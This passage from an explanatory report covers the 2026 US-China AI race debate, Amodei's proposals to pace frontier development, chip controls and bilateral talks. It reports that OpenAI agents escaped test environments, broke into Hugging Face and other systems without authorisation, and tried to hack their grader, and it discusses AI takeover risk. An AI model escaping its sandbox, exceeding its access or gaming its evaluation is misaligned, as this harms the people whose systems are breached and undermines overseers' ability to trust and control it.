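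He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests AI, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent to that cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he thought were the next likely demands. Together, these would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times.

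Selling chips to China would matter far more. Alexander takes his figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The table converts his figures into time in the same way. It also includes a much more expensive scenario, which he raises as an objection to his own argument, in which ten rules each add 10 percent to the cost of training.

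| Situation | American advantage in computing power | Approximate lead from chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 times | 30 months |
| Smuggling continues | 10 times | 20 months |
| Smuggling, plus the safety rules he expects | 9.8 times | 20 months, less about 5 days |
| Smuggling, plus ten rules at 10 percent each | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| The United States sells China advanced chips | about 2 times | 6 months |

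Five days would not decide the race. Alexander is also right that anyone who opposes these rules for fear of China should be much more alarmed by chip sales. He notes that David Sacks, who led the campaign against safety rules in the White House, also worked to loosen the chip controls. The United States has since allowed some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either.

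One of his numbers is out of date. If some of the best models now need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, their training runs cost far less than $25 billion. For a run that cost $250 million, $25 million of testing would add 10 percent to the cost. A company can spread that expense over its whole research budget, so the burden is still small, though no longer negligible for a newcomer.

Rules that delay developers are a harder problem, because extra chips can't make up for the delay. Suppose a law made every developer wait three months for an outside audit before training its next model. The wait would be minor with a 20-month lead, but it would use up nearly half of the seven-month lead that Epoch measured. Alexander's estimate holds for the rules he examined, which require tests and disclosure but no such wait. It doesn't apply to a long pause by one country, though he answers that most people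 who want a pause want it to bind China too.

He also thinks safety rules might lengthen the lead. California's law makes companies explain how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. American caution might also help those arguing for caution in China.

### Whether talk of a race could start one

Transformer warns that talk of a race could be a "self-fulfilling prophecy". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that supporters of racing commonly reply that China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, such talk does little harm.

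The record so far doesn't fit either view well. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and nine years later Beijing has neither pooled its chips nor set a date for AGI, so talk alone seems to provoke it only weakly. But China has reacted to what the United States does, as its response to Mythos Preview showed. A Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic said that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Chinese companies set out to build their own versions, and AsiaOne links the model to the worries behind Beijing's new controls.

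An American company provoked that response by building something, and it would probably have done so even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. Aschenbrenner had predicted that leaps in American AI would prompt Beijing to act. Rhetoric still affects how each side interprets what the other builds. A Chinese official who reads that the United States seeks "global dominance" in AI has less reason to believe that a model like Mythos Preview is for defence.

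Race talk also makes cooperation harder to defend at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international rules on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Soon afterwards, according to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI.

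## The comparison challenged and the dispute over pace, 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Four months earlier, his company had urged Washington to lengthen the American lead over China, and he still wanted that lead. His essay started a dispute over how much the United States could safely slow down. Around the same time, several writers attacked the nuclear comparison.

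### How AI differs from the bomb

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) writes that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison for AI, ahead of electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that apply lessons from the nuclear field to AI.

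Gibbons thinks three parts of the comparison need closer study: who commands the technology, how people keep it safe, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. Chris Wright and the US-China commission invoked the original project to call for speed, but Gibbons concludes that the government needs "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power in company heads such as Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Some members of Congress want to require more than one person to decide on the first use of nuclear weapons, as some other nuclear powers already do. The same remedy should be easier to apply to AI, because a company can wait weeks for someone else to check a model, while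 a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles.

Gibbons also quotes two experts who wrote in Foreign Affairs about the problems with the nuclear comparison. They found nothing in the nuclear world like the "public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". This counts against the race argument, because a country can hardly keep an advantage that its companies sell to everyone. But people who want to race worry more about the models that laboratories keep to themselves, above all those that speed up AI research, and selling other models does not give rivals access to these.

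Public release makes safety proposals modelled on nuclear control harder to apply. The Franck committee of 1945 could suggest rationing uranium ore, but nobody can ration a model that people have already downloaded. Public release also lets anyone test a Chinese model on the day it comes out, so a mistake like the missile gap would not last long, though one could still arise over secret models.

The historian Adam Tooze, in a Financial Times column, concentrates on who owns AI and who pays for it. He thinks talk of Los Alamos flatters the present by recalling brilliant scientists who served a just war and wrestled with their consciences. He describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy, which began an age of publicly funded university research. AI, by contrast, grew out of private companies that made their money from search engines and advertising. They first paid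 for it with their own cash, but turned to Wall Street and risky bonds as spending rose.

Tooze's contrast is slightly oversimplified, judging by his own figures. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed to keep the money coming. But the government was the only customer for the bombs and could have cancelled the work. No official can cancel today's AI effort in the same way, because private customers and investors pay for most of it.

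Private ownership weakens the race argument, because American companies would keep competing with one another even if China gave up, and the winner would be a company with interests of its own. It also weakens the lesson Haydn Belfield drew from the missile gap. He hoped good evidence about a rival could stop an unnecessary sprint. Proof that China isn't racing would do little to slow companies chasing the same customers.

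AI's many uses also create problems for both sides. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as an example for AI, and Altman has argued for a similar body. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy based on the nuclear comparison "conceptually flawed", especially because AI is a general-purpose technology. A general-purpose technology is unlikely to give one country every advantage at once, so there is less to gain from racing for it. It is also harder to restrict than a bomb, because broad restrictions would affect hospitals and factories. Regulators could avoid much of that problem by limiting research on the most advanced models and leaving existing uses alone.

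A race without a finish line gives a government no natural point at which to stop, and regulators, who lack one too, would have to decide where to set the limit. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment raises this problem in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). A slower pace could mean limits on what models can do, on computing power, or on how companies divide their resources between running current models and building new ones.

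AI systems may also act on their own, which weakens the argument for racing much more than the case for caution. A country can lock a bomb away, but it may gain nothing from winning a race to build an AI it can't control. Nuclear history can't show how likely such a loss of control is, so safety advocates need evidence from AI itself, and they found some in the summer of 2026.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

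That summer, agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He adds that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

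His other reason for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. He thinks it has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him, because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the dangers of those early models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

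Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but would spend more time making them safe.

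Under Amodei's plan, the democracies can slow down by themselves only for as long as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party lasts, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. Amodei therefore also asks Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chip controls would extend the lead and so allow a longer slowdown. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed much the same approach in 2024, but he wanted a government project to build up the lead first.

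On current figures, the American lead over China is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Epoch AI measured it at only seven months. If American companies delayed by 12 months and China kept its pace, China would end up five months ahead. To prevent that, either chip controls would have to widen the lead to at least a year, or China would have to slow down too.

Amodei's views on China had changed much less than his views on speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January, Amodei (2026) warned that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He regretted that politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks, and blamed part of the backlash on sensational warnings in earlier years. He also wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and opposed giving its AI industry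 "a giant boost" in the years that mattered most, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. By his own account, he became convinced only in the few months before September that companies had to slow down.

The communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A speed limit for everyone could protect the company in front. Outside evaluators could catch Anthropic breaking its own promises, which answers part of this objection but leaves open who should choose the speed.

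### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

Amodei says that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. He argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei asserts the danger without showing how a lead would turn into domination. Different countries could lead in the scores of their best models, in cyber defence, in robots and in the number of factories that use AI. A small advantage might also disappear when a rival releases its next model.

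A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories, engineers, trained units and a way to move equipment to the battlefield before it can win a war with drones. Bauschard would take a claim of danger more seriously if the people making it named a specific gap, such as a Chinese system able to attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or counter.

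Recent evidence suggests that such gaps can open. About five months passed between Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview and the discovery that a Chinese model was comparably good at cyberattacks. If a Chinese company had developed such a model first and its government had kept it secret, American networks would have been exposed for a similar period. This supports Amodei's concern about short leads, although exposure to cyberattacks falls far short of military domination.

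Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself. He says Amodei warns that AI built in American laboratories might escape human control, yet treats the same AI as an obedient weapon when writing about China. The charge is only half right, because Amodei's first reason for fearing a Chinese lead is that China might lose control of its AI. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would keep control.

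Amodei's best defence is that he cites the Chinese threat to limit a slowdown, whereas most people who cite it want to speed up. If he exaggerates the threat, companies will slow down less than they safely could. If he is right and companies ignore him, China might take the lead while building AI less carefully. Someone unsure whether he is exaggerating could reasonably accept his limit for now and ask for better evidence.

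Chip controls give American companies more time to be careful, but they also give China more reason to fear what those companies will build. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for never discussing the security dilemma.

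### Whether the United States can afford it

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought defends slowing down with an argument that does not depend on a long lead in models. He takes the safety case for slowing down as given and considers only American national security. Under the kind of rule he has in mind, companies might cap the computing power they use for research but would continue to sell and use AI.

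Parrack first doubts that a slower pace would cause much delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Its agents also took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier developer might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also have time to protect its models from theft. Parrack thinks the lead in models is close to an illusion without that protection.

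His main argument is about chips. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so he thinks an advantage of 3.5 times makes research only about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) when the two sides' models are equally good. The table extends the same rule to a laboratory that holds back some of its computing power.

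| Research computing, compared with the Chinese rival | Share of the American laboratory's total | Research speed, compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 57% | 1.4 times |
| Equal | 29% | Equal |

In the middle row, the American laboratory still pulls ahead while it spends 43 percent of its computing power on safety, security or customers.

Parrack considers the objection that China might respond by pooling its chips. If China put all of them into one project and four American companies split the American total equally, each company would still have 2.25 times as much computing power as China, and would do research about 1.5 times as fast if it used all of it. The companies would still have some margin for caution, though a smaller one.

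Parrack adds that even if both countries had equally good models, the United States would have far more AI at work. Parrack counts China's computing power as 1 and America's as 9. If China used half of its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, China would have 0.5 left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American laboratories each matched China's research, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

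This argument is the strongest answer to the fear that any slowdown would let China win the race, but it assumes that having more chips produces a lead. So far the lead has been small, since Chinese models have stayed within about seven months of American ones despite the chip shortage. If Chinese laboratories have kept up by copying American models, slowing down is less risky, because a laboratory that learns from those models will improve more slowly when they do, and once it catches up it has to find the next advance with far fewer chips. The argument fails if the export controls collapse, or if one clever method matters more than thousands of experiments.

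### Washington and Beijing both object

Hsiao (2026) reports that President Trump described the push for an AI slowdown as a conspiracy that helps China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not proposed a halt. Leavy (2026) backed the president in an UnHerd article, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Other American officials had been making the race argument all year. In June Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks warned that China was eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*). In July Jacob Helberg, by then an under secretary of state, contrasted China's state-led approach with Washington's. But he also defended brief limits on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic,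 China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*), so his belief in the race evidently didn't stop him from accepting a delay for security.

Stan quotes China's commerce ministry, which called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state newspaper Global Times carried criticism from three researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chip supply and widen the American lead. Another, Liu Shaoshan, argued that once people say AI will decide national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

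Xiang's complaint describes a real difficulty. Soviet diplomats made a similar complaint in 1946, when the United States offered to give up its bombs only after everyone else had accepted controls. Some Americans made the same complaint about Amodei. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it. Amodei's supporters can reply that without the chip controls, the United States would have less time to spend on safety and less to offer in a negotiation.

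Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks China's rejection probably reflects the current rivalry and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Leicht also sees obstacles in Washington. Companies that agree to slow down together might break competition law, and some argue that the president could use that law to stop them. If one large company refused to join, the danger could remain almost as great as before.

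### Talks with China

The governments kept talking, and during Xi Jinping's state visit in September the White House announced the channel for reporting AI incidents. The step is modest but practical. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Australian ones, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi had called for cooperation on AI beforehand. At the meeting, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A government can want both control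 and speed, so this was not an endorsement of slower development.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither side is committed to much until officials specify the guardrails in writing. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed a definition. He had ordered American agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general.

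Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position would allow an agreement between the two countries but not a worldwide system of inspection. Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists chips among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the improvement in relations.

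### Speed limits and a conditional pause

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned his September plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on the speed of self-improvement and a wider power to pace development. Amodei notes that the White House has since recommended that the whole industry take steps like embedding evaluators. Under the outline, the government could block a dangerous model's release or its use inside the company that built it. Company heads now make these decisions alone, and the government would become a second decision-maker, as in proposals to limit a president's power to launch nuclear weapons.

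The speed limit avoids the problem of defining AGI. A company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait and delay one large training run by six weeks.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", estimates the resulting delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasted, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The postponed training run would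 cause a delay of only two or three days. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, the longer wait would use up two to five months of a seven-month lead, so the United States could adopt it and stay narrowly ahead as long as nothing else went wrong. But he thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He wants to go much further than Amodei, but he too accepts a version of the race argument if China won't slow down.

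Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, also wants more caution than Amodei does. He complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example along the way. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Amodei backs three bills meant to do this: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

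Amodei rejected a pause in the November essay as "both infeasible and undesirable". On 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support one if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This condition fits his claim that a pause is infeasible better than his claim that it is undesirable. It also makes verification the central problem. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for the tools to pace automated AI research, but Singer says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.
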